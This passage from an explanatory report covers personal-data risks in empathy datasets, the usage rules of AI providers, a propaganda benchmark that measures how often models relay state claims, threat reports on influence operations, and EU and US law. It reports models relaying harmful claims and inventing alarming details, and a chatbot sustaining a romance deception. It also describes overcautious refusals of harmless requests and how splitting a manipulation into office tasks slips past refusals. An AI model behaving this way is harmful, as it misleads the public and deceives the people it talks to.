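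Somebody who can't get the data can also collect their own, probably cheaply, judging by the payments that Omitaomu and colleagues report. They paid each worker $1 per conversation and a bonus of up to $2 for a long one, which comes to at most $3,000 for 500 two-person conversations. Three workers then labelled each conversation for each of four qualities, at up to $1 per label, which adds at most $6,000. These sums leave out the entry survey, Amazon's fees and a good deal of staff time, but they are small for a company or a political campaign.

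An operator could also spend the money better. The labels for each turn are of little use for predicting personality, so the operator could skip them. The same $3,000 would pay for one conversation each from 1,000 people instead of 13 each from 75, and a model learning how personality shows in writing would benefit far more from the larger number of people.

This is the main reason to expect that restricting Empathic Conversations would do little to defend against influence bots. Restricting therapy transcripts or years of private messages would deny an operator more, because such data is much harder to collect.

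There is a stronger case for restricting Empathic Conversations to protect its 75 participants than to hinder manipulative bots. A bot operator can use data from other people instead, but participants can't make their income and personality scores private again once they are public.

### What redaction removes

Redaction means deleting or masking details that identify someone. Omitaomu and colleagues checked the conversations in their dataset by hand and kept the unprocessed data on a secure server. For larger collections, researchers use software that finds names, places and phone numbers and replaces them with general labels such as "city".

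The dataset's makers followed US guidance on removing identifying details from health records. One of its two methods lists 18 kinds of identifier to delete, such as names, email addresses and exact dates. The list doesn't include personality, gender, income, education or ethnicity, so a dataset can pass this test and still contain these details, which are useful for profiling people.

The remaining details, combined, can also identify people. The participants fall into two genders, six levels of education and five ethnic groups, which makes 60 possible combinations for 75 people, before counting age and income. Only two participants went to a technical or vocational school, and only one chose "Other" for ethnicity. A colleague who knew that someone with that background had taken part could look up their personality scores.

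A participant who obtained the file could also find their own words in it, and with them their chat partner's age, income and emotional stability. They would not learn the partner's name unless it came up in the chat. The risk to most participants is modest, because an outsider would first need to know that they took part.

Readers can also infer traits from redacted text, based on what people talk about and how they write. Suppose a participant wrote, "After twelve-hour nights on the ward I come home to my two boys, and I kept thinking of those mothers." The sentence contains no name, place name or identifying number to delete, but most readers would still guess that the writer is a nurse and a mother, probably in her thirties or forties. Deleting every clue would remove almost the whole sentence.

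The test by Zaman and Garimella described earlier was in effect a test of redaction. They removed messages in which people described themselves, and a model could still often infer gender and country. Staab and colleagues ran Reddit users' comments through a commercial anonymisation tool and found that GPT-4 could still infer many of the users' attributes. Such tools are designed to hide people's identities rather than their characteristics, so this isn't really a fault in them.

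### Rewriting the text

If deleting details isn't enough, rewording the text can remove the remaining clues, but people are bad at this. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Wang, Peddinti and colleagues showed 240 Americans short texts and asked what an AI could infer about the writer. The participants did little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT did better than the participants, and Rescriber, a tool made for this purpose, did worse.

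The participants mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective approach. Being vaguer worked better. For example, "I kept thinking of those mothers on the drive home from the ward" might be paraphrased as "Driving back from the hospital, I couldn't get those mums out of my head", which still suggests the writer is a nurse. A vaguer version, such as "I kept thinking of them after work", removes that clue.

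Language models can do this systematically. In *Large Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues set up a loop:

1. One model reads the text, guesses the writer's attributes and explains which words led to each guess.
2. Another model changes those words and leaves the rest alone.
3. The first model tries again on the new version, and the process repeats for several rounds.

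Anonymising text in repeated rounds protected people better than a commercial anonymisation tool and kept more of the text's meaning. In a study with 50 people, readers preferred the results. However, some attributes could still be guessed after the last round.

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) went further by rewriting a text so that it suggests a false personal detail about its author, for instance by making a nurse sound like a shop assistant. This cut correct inferences by more than 90%. The method suits forum users who want privacy, but in a research dataset it would introduce false information about the participants. That would mislead both profilers and legitimate researchers, such as a psychologist studying how nurses talk about disasters.

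Another weakness of all these methods is that their users can test the text only against existing models. A newer model may find clues in the released text that older ones missed, and nobody can rewrite the copies that people have already downloaded.

Rewriting text to anonymise it is unusually damaging to empathy datasets. Participants in Empathic Conversations came across as more empathic when they related the news to their own lives, and an anonymiser would delete that kind of remark. A perfect anonymiser would also remove all self-disclosure, which is one of the dataset's labels. The conversations would then be safer to publish but of little use for studying what people reveal to each other.

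A fair test would be to train the same model separately on the original and rewritten essays, and compare how well each version predicts the writers' empathy scores and personalities. Rewriting would be worthwhile if the personality predictions became much less accurate while the empathy predictions stayed about as accurate. The makers didn't report such a test, and with 75 people it would be hard to tell a real drop in the accuracy of the personality predictions from chance.

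### Between open release and refusal

The simplest compromise is to publish the conversations but not the traits. The 2024 competition suggests that this would have inconvenienced few people. Giorgi and colleagues gave every team the demographics and personality scores, which those predicting state empathy could choose to use. Of the 12 teams that described their systems, only one used the demographics and trait empathy to help its predictions. Only three of the 14 teams entered the personality track. The organisers could have given the trait columns to those teams under a signed agreement and the rest of the data to everybody.

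Some research does need the traits. With them, Omitaomu and colleagues found that:

- women reported more distress than men but not significantly more empathy
- people over 35 reported less of both, although readers saw more emotion in what they wrote
- agreeable people reported more empathy, and extraverts less

Researchers also need demographics to check whether a model works equally well for everyone. Hasan and colleagues found that Llama's scores disagreed with those of Hispanic or Latino writers, and could not have noticed this if the dataset didn't record ethnicity. Deleting that column to protect the group would also make it harder to see when a model treats the group badly.

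Makers can also publish the traits less precisely, with ages in decades and each personality trait as "high" or "low". This makes participants harder to identify, but does much less to prevent someone from training a predictor. If a trait follows a bell curve, splitting it into high and low at the average multiplies its correlation with anything else by √(2/π), or about 0.80. A predictor that has a correlation of 0.30 with the exact scores would have a correlation of 0.24 with the high/low labels.

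Removing the speaker IDs would go further, because it would make it harder to collect the 13 or so conversations that belong to one person. But if the rows still list the same unusual combination of age, income and education, anyone can match them again. The makers would also have to withhold those traits or make them less precise.

| Option | What it makes harder | What remains possible | What research loses |
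|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the traits | Training a personality predictor on this data | Guessing traits with a general model | Studies of traits, checks for bias |
| Publish coarse traits | Recognising a participant | Training a slightly worse predictor | Some precision |
| Remove speaker IDs | Collecting one person's texts | Matching rows by their traits, if these remain | Studies of one person over time |
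| Rewrite the text | Guessing traits from clues | Guessing from clues the rewriting missed | Natural language, self-disclosure |
| Allow analysis only on a secure server | Copying the data | Misuse of results or models that leave the server | Speed and convenience |

A secure server offers the most control. Researchers log in and analyse the data there, but can't download it. Staff check the results before releasing them. The UK Data Service, a national archive, runs a system like this for sensitive survey and business data. If a researcher is careless or dishonest, the archive can end their access, and they keep no copy of the data.

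Competitions can work in a similar way. For years, teams in PAN, the author-profiling contest, have submitted their software for the organisers to run on test data the teams never see. The WASSA organisers did a small part of this by keeping the test answers on CodaLab, where Singh and colleagues had to upload their predictions to get a score. The organisers could also have kept the training data's personality scores on the server and trained each team's program there. That would have been more work for them and more frustrating for teams trying to find out why their program had failed.

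Because there are so few participants, the staff who check the results have to be careful. Only one participant chose "Other" as their ethnic group, so publishing average income by ethnic group would reveal that person's income. Archives usually refuse to release figures based on fewer than a minimum number of people, often ten. Under that rule, the dataset's makers could publish an average only for White participants.

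Trained models are the hardest case. Letting researchers take a personality predictor off the server also releases the ability that the 2022 warning was about, and a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training text. But if the model has to stay there, other scientists can't check it or build on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish how well the model worked and let other researchers test it on the server.

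Someone also has to pay for all this for as long as the data is of interest. A dissertation grant partly funded the work of Omitaomu and colleagues, and a team like that can't staff a secure facility for ten years, though it could give the data to an archive that already runs one. A secure facility is probably more protection than the threat of influence bots justifies for 500 conversations that an operator could replace for a few thousand dollars. It makes more sense for recordings such as those in EmpathicStories++, where people told personal stories on camera at home and redacting the transcript would not hide their faces.

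## What do AI providers' usage rules achieve?

Usage rules make some influence operations harder to run, and enforcing the rules has exposed several that were linked to states. The rules do much less to prevent the misuse described in the 2022 warning, because a request to infer someone's mood or write a kind reply looks the same whoever sends it. They also do little to restrict open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers.

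Dataset makers rarely find out what recipients do with the data. A company that runs a model for its customers can more easily find out how they use it, because every request passes through the company's computers.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in their current form on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is undated, but ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026 as its effective date. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) last changed on 17 December 2024. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of open-weight models from 2025.

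| Company | Manipulation and covert influence | Passing a bot off as human | Inferring traits and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use to "manipulate or deceive people" or exploit their vulnerabilities; no political campaigning | Covered by general bans on deceit and impersonation | No "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes"; no inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
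| Anthropic | No "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" that impair people's decisions; no networks of fake accounts or outlets | No "bots that claim to be human"; consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI | No systems for inferring emotions, except for medical or safety reasons or where people have agreed |
| Google | No fraud; no misleading claims about government or democratic processes in order to deceive | No "claiming it was created solely by a human" in order to deceive | No tracking or monitoring without consent; nothing specific on inferring traits |
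| Meta (Llama 4) | No disinformation, fake reviews or other "fake online engagement" | No presenting the model's output as human-generated | No inferring "private or sensitive information", including demographics, without the legal right to do so |

All four companies forbid running a malicious influence bot. Their rules on inferring personality are less consistent. OpenAI prohibits "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on their personal traits. Read literally, this covers a psychologist scoring consenting volunteers as well as a scammer. Google's policy has no equivalent. None of the four companies restricts a warm tone, and a sensible rule against one is hard to imagine.

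OpenAI also has the clearest rule against personalised persuasion in politics. In a help article on campaigning, it prohibits "individualized or segmented campaign messages", even if a person checks them before they go out. It also prohibits using its tools to decide which voter should get which message. Anthropic's rules restricted voter targeting in 2025, but its current election rules don't mention targeting and focus on deception, such as fake endorsements. A party that openly sends each voter an argument about their worries might therefore break OpenAI's rules but comply with Anthropic's.

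These rules bind customers. They don't prevent OpenAI or Meta from using people's conversations to choose ads, as both companies do.

### How companies enforce them

Developers enforce their usage rules first by training models to decline requests that break them. Some also add filters that block a reply before the user receives it.

The second is monitoring. According to Google's developer page *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan requests for violations such as hate speech and harassment, and staff also look for misuse. Meta's terms for the models it hosts, as ConductAtlas recorded them in August 2026, let the company keep customers' content as needed to detect violations.

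The third is taking access away. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close their account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, explains that Google sends notices first, may impose restrictions after repeated violations, and allows appeals.

### How often models decline propaganda

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 17 models help with state propaganda. Each week, the researchers' software collects about a million articles and posts from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them, removes duplicates and samples 50. The researchers then ask every model, using four wordings of the request, to write social media posts supporting each claim. The requests don't mention where the claim came from or whether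 it is true.

Another model labels whether the reply contains a post, and whether the post keeps the claim, makes it worse, tones it down or leaves it out. The main score is the share of replies that keep the claim or make it worse, and on this measure the model's labels matched human labels 92.3% of the time.

The table gives the results for July 2026. The last column is a control, in which the researchers asked for posts about harmless facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics.

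| Model | Wrote no post (%) | Passed on the harmful claim (%) | Passed on the harmless fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9 | 9.0 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 79.9 | 10.0 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 44.2 | 13.2 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 47.2 | 25.3 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 44.5 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.2 | 49.1 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.4 | 53.6 | 97 |
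| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.6 | 61.7 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 17.3 | 63.8 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (Google) | 27.0 | 65.7 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 15.0 | 66.5 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.3 | 66.6 | 96 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 13.1 | 75.6 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 14.9 | 78.3 | 97 |
| Ministral 3B, 8B and 14B (Mistral) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 87.9 to 90.7 | 95 to 97 |

Whether a model passes on a harmful claim depends more on the company that made it than on its size. Anthropic's three models did so in at most 13.2% of replies, and Mistral's in at least 87.9%. Mistral's models also added made-up details more than 60% of the time. In one example, the reply added a passage about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" to a claim about a disease.

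A model can withhold help even when it writes the requested post. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but it toned down the claim in 35.4% of replies and omitted it from about another 20%.

Caution can also interfere with harmless requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 relayed the harmless fact only 70% of the time, partly because it added unrequested advice on journalism ethics, which the judge counted as toning the fact down. Some refusals are unrelated to harm. When the researchers asked for posts about true facts critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests, DeepSeek V4 Flash relayed only 18% of them, compared with 96% of the harmless facts.

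The exact order of the models is uncertain because the newest ones had only about a week of data, roughly 200 replies each. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 could easily be chance. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. Some of the claims were misleading or impossible to verify rather than plainly false, so a model that passed one on was not always spreading a falsehood.

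Refusals can also weaken from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5's predecessor passed on only about 3% of the claims. The bigger limitation is that an operator needs only one model that complies, so one company's strict model protects the public only to the extent that the alternatives are worse, more expensive or equally strict.

### Why profiling and warmth are hard to refuse

In this test, the content of the claim gave the model a reason to refuse. Most requests of the kind covered by the 2022 warning would contain no such reason. Suppose someone pastes in ten messages and asks what the writer is worried about and how to reply kindly. The person asking could be a teacher with a struggling pupil, a daughter writing to her estranged father, a charity's fundraiser or a romance scammer. The harm depends on what that person does with the answer, which the model can't observe.

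A manipulator can also easily split the work into ordinary office tasks, such as summarising a customer's interests, choosing the most moving of three stories or making a letter friendlier. A model that receives only one of these requests has no evidence of the plan behind it.

Stricter refusals would mostly block honest users if honest requests vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such requests comes from a manipulator, and that a model refuses 90% of manipulators and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 90 from manipulators and 4,995 from other people, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct. These numbers are invented, and no published test suggests that models can spot manipulators nearly this well.

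The romance-baiting experiment points the same way, since its chatbot kept up the deception while running on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Consent would be a good criterion because it distinguishes a volunteer from a scammer's target, and Anthropic and Meta both use it in some form. But a model can't check whether a stranger has agreed to have their messages analyzed, so the rule depends on the customer's honesty.

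### What monitoring has found

Monitoring suits the problem better because a company can compare many conversations. It can notice when one account writes as forty different people, even if a single warm message under a woman's name would be unremarkable.

*Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), from OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, describes a small group of ChatGPT users who wrote in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. They used ChatGPT to produce posts and biographies for X accounts that posed as journalists and analysts, and to translate messages meant to draw information out of people, including an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic policy. OpenAI banned the accounts.

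The group claimed in its material to use machine learning to find influential voices online. OpenAI couldn't verify this claim, which, like those in the GoLaxy documents, may have been sales talk.

OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the six-level Breakout Scale. It put the public part of VAGue Focus at the low end of level 2, which means activity on several platforms but little sign that real people spread the content. The largest account had 17,000 followers, but it had probably belonged to someone else before. OpenAI had too little evidence to judge what the private messages achieved.

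OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a more elaborate case on 25 August 2026. Accounts in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports that the institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies, according to Constantinescu's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (2026).

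Most of the posts got few views, although some of the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of level 3, where there are some signs of real people picking up the content. Brandt considers the infrastructure more notable than the reach, because the operators used AI to create personas, profile photos and videos, and to write posts without the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. The institute disputed press coverage of the report, and its website was still publishing when Brandt wrote.

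Some operations do not stay small. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under false names. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation level 5, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories planted in established media seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

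But AI wrote relatively little of the Russian operation's public material. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The operation's front organisation, the Social Research Center, employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published seems to have been these employees' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The reports to superiors look like routine office work, but they gave OpenAI a record of what the operators said they had done.

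### What the reports can't count

Threat reports cover only the operations that a company found and chose to publish, so they don't show how many took place. The reported operations may also differ from the rest. Careless operators are probably easier to catch, which would make the reported cases less effective than the typical one. But an operation that reaches millions of people attracts more investigators, which would skew the reports the other way.

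The Breakout Scale also measures public spread, which is the wrong measure for the part of the 2022 warning that concerns private manipulation. A bot that befriends a widow and talks her out of her savings has no public reach. The same problem arose on a small scale with VAGue Focus, where OpenAI could rate the posts but not the private messages.

The misuse in these cases consists mostly of invented people and institutions. In the campaign described in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), for example, accounts that probably originated in China posed as Americans from various backgrounds to criticise data centres. Profiling appears in another case study, where OpenAI banned users apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One had asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another had asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. Neither request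 involved personality or emotions, and ChatGPT returned only public information.

A ban takes away an operator's accounts and sets back their work. It doesn't remove the fake institute's website, and the operator can switch to another company's model. The information a provider shares may be more useful than the ban. After reviewing what OpenAI had shared about the Burke Institute, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram and discovered attempts to place fabricated papers on genuine research sites. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such reports routinely, as social media companies already do.

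### Models that run without their developer

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor conversations or close accounts when operators run the model on their own computers. The only remaining means of enforcement is the refusals trained into the model, and the developer can't correct those in copies that people have already downloaded. In the propaganda test, the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B and the three Ministral models passed on between 66.5% and 90.7% of the harmful claims.

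Such models no longer require special equipment. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a version of a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, runs offline on a powerful home computer. In the model card, a document that describes the model and its intended uses, Meta "strongly" recommends adding guardrails. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that model cards "are not enforceable contracts".

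Developers can write restrictions into the licence instead. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, let anyone use, change and share a model, except for a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who shares the model must apply the same restrictions. BLOOM, a language model that an international research collaboration released in 2022, has such a licence. Among other things, the licence forbids spreading machine-written text, including through bots, without making clear that a machine wrote it.

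Usage rules give an AI developer grounds to demand that a website take down a version of its model built for a forbidden purpose. Otherwise they have the same strengths and weaknesses as a research-only condition on a dataset. A developer who discovers a breach may still have to identify an anonymous operator in another country.

Some developers are moving away from such restrictions. Meta's Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't limit what people use the model for. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomes this as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". It probably is for most programmers, who no longer need to work out whether their product breaks a vague rule. But someone who uses the model to infer strangers' demographics without permission may break the law without breaking the licence. Doing the same with Llama 4 would break its licence.

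### Labels and platform detection

Once a bot is talking to people, the remaining checks are labels and the platform's own detection. A platform can easily label the bots it runs itself. On its apps, Meta (2025) marks replies that its AI writes for businesses as "generated by AI". For other bots, labelling depends on the operator's cooperation, even when a provider's rules or the law require it. A scammer won't label a bot that poses as a friend, and if people come to expect labels, an unlabelled bot may seem more human.

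Earlier experiments found only a small penalty for AI-labelled advice, which suggests that even an accurate label has a limited effect. A label also doesn't show what the operator wants. Labels are most useful to people who would prefer not to talk to a bot at all.

Platforms can look for bots that don't identify themselves. They have information such as when accounts post, which ones act together and who responds, while AI providers have the drafts and instructions. The exchange between OpenAI and Meta was useful because each company had information the other lacked.

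Reddit detected some of the Zurich team's accounts but missed others, and a swarm could be harder to spot. If an operator uses an open-weight model, platform detection is the only check described here that doesn't depend on the model's refusals or the operator's honesty. Detection works best against groups of accounts, so a single bot that writes to one lonely person over a long period leaves very little to detect.

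## What does the law forbid?

EU law bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't ban inferring a customer's mood or personality from their messages, although privacy law sets conditions. US law is patchier and mostly targets bots that hide that they are bots. Unlike a provider's usage rules, these laws also apply to people who run open-weight models on their own computers, but authorities can't enforce them without identifying those people.

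### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's main law on AI, the 2024 AI Act, takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates in July 2026 but left the bans most relevant to persuasion and profiling unchanged.

| Rule in the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities, and on inferring emotions at work and in education | Since 2 February 2025 |
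| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those meant to recognise emotions or influence votes | From 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026 |

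Until December 2027, the delay allows a company to sell a system designed to sway voters, such as a political bot, without meeting the high-risk requirements, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight. The bans still apply to such systems.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission had proposed changes to EU privacy law in the same package, but those were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

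The European Commission set out its reading of the original bans in February 2025, in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

### The ban on manipulation

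Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to "materially distort" people's behaviour. This means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
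4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Manipulative and deceptive techniques are closer to the 2022 warning than subliminal ones. The European Commission gives an example of a manipulative system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. Its example of deception is a chatbot that scams people by impersonating a friend or relative. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice, have little to do with text bots.

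The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission points out that a system can learn to manipulate from training data or human feedback. A real product that behaved like the simulated therapy chatbot trained on approval could break the ban even though its developer only wanted good ratings. If the manipulation is incidental, a developer who has taken suitable precautions has a defence.

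The third condition excludes minor influence. Authorities normally consider how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. They also need a plausible causal link between the technique and the decision. They don't have to prove that the profile made the difference, so the weak results of the experiments on tailoring needn't prevent them from showing this link. If a bot spent six weeks posing as a woman's friend and then asked for money, the false friendship would be enough to explain why she paid.

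The harm in the fourth condition can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission would consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. An app that is merely more engaging because it seems human doesn't qualify. A single manipulative reply to a goodbye, like those described earlier, would almost certainly not meet the condition because it delays people so briefly, but the same tactic might meet it if used every night on a lonely teenager.

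### Where persuasion ends

Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself. In the European Commission's example, a company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to support them better, is using persuasion. A company that does so secretly, to offer products at higher prices when people are most likely to buy, is using manipulation. Both may use the same model, but they differ in whether customers know about the analysis and whether it serves their interests. These criteria are similar to the two tests for manipulation discussed in connection with companion apps.

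Even the second company breaks the ban only if it is likely to cause significant harm. Overcharging one person by €5 for headphones probably isn't enough, but the number of people affected also counts.

The fine for breaking any of these bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

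### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority has to show that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm, but not that it used a hidden or deceptive technique or impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision.

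The European Commission's examples include scams aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and ads for predatory loans aimed at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can also count as a specific economic situation.

The ban on exploiting weaknesses doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can experience it. It doesn't cover personality either, so a scammer who picks out the most agreeable people on a list is exploiting a weakness outside the ban. The European Commission notes that the general ban on manipulation may still protect lonely people, but then an authority also has to prove the use of a manipulative or deceptive technique.

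The rules draw some odd distinctions. An authority can rely on the easier rule when a bot uses an 85-year-old's failing memory to sell her worthless insurance, but it needs the harder rule when the bot uses a 40-year-old's recent divorce to sell him the same policy.

### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger.

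Inferring emotions from written text appears to fall outside the ban. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, an emotion recognition system identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data, such as a facial image, comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, and CMS both report that the Commission's guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text.

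The law firm Freshfields notes that typing patterns count as biometric data under the guidelines. An employer would therefore break the ban by inferring stress from the rhythm of an employee's keystrokes, but not by inferring it from the words the employee typed.

The Court of Justice could still apply the ban to systems that don't use biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions and doesn't mention biometric data. The limit to biometric data comes from the Act's definition of "emotion recognition system", a term that article doesn't use, and from the Act's preamble and the non-binding guidelines.

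Under the Commission's reading, an employer could use a model trained on Empathic Conversations to score the distress in staff emails without breaking this ban, though privacy and employment law might still forbid it. The employer would break the ban if it analysed the same staff with a model trained on the faces and voices in EmpathicStories++.

### Telling people that a bot is a bot

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

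Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. This can include a small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. The company has to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but Article 50 doesn't require it to reveal that the chatbot asks friendly questions to find out what the customer might buy.

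The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, but this doesn't cover someone who runs a scam from home. The European Commission doesn't regard criminal activity as purely personal, even when the person makes no money from it.

### The research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Omnibus didn't change either exemption.

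A psychologist who trains a personality model on Empathic Conversations and tests it on held-back essays is clearly exempt. A secret experiment like the one on Reddit is a harder case. The researchers could argue that they built the system only for research, but they couldn't rely on the exemption for early testing, because the experiment took place in real-world conditions.

The exemption also becomes harder to claim once a lab publishes its model for anyone to use. Most of the Act doesn't apply to free and open-source systems, but the European Commission says the bans and disclosure duties still do.

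### Profiling under EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers written text as well as faces. It defines profiling as automatically using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or economic situation. Estimating someone's personality from their chat messages is a form of profiling.

A company can legally profile people if it tells them and has a valid legal basis, such as their consent or a legitimate interest that their rights don't override. If someone objects to being profiled for direct marketing, the company must stop.

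Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use them. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice decided in 2022 that these rules also cover data from which someone can deduce such details. Lithuania's ethics commission had to publish certain people's declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court reasoned that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing special category data.

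By the same logic, a bot that infers a man's religion from his messages is processing sensitive data, even if he never mentioned his religion. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. This matters for language models because their guesses about people are often wrong. The European Commission also cites the case for the rule that Meta needs consent to personalise ads using data from outside its own services.

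The GDPR doesn't treat personality, age, gender, income or loneliness as special categories of data, so most of the traits in the 2022 warning get only its ordinary protection. A prediction that someone has depression is health data, which is a special category. It's less clear whether a prediction of low emotional stability also counts, though a regulator could argue that it reveals something about the person's mental health.

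National data protection authorities enforce these rules. In 2025, Italy's authority fined the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because the company lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data.

### Ads and interfaces on platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from showing people ads based on profiling that uses the special categories, even if those people consent. It also bans them from showing ads based on profiling to users they know to be minors.

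Personality isn't a special category of data, so a platform that follows the GDPR may still show nightlife ads to adults whose posts suggest they are extraverts. Meta's promise not to use conversations about religion, health or politics to choose ads therefore adds little to what EU law would require anyway.

The DSA also bans "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that mislead or pressure people into choices they didn't intend. The European Commission considers these manipulation or deception under the AI Act if they are likely to cause significant harm.

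### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its oldest rule aimed directly at bots is a Californian law in force since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot isn't liable. The law doesn't cover a bot that poses as a neighbour to turn people against a trade agreement, unless the operator is trying to influence an election.

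New York and California have since passed laws on companion chatbots.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
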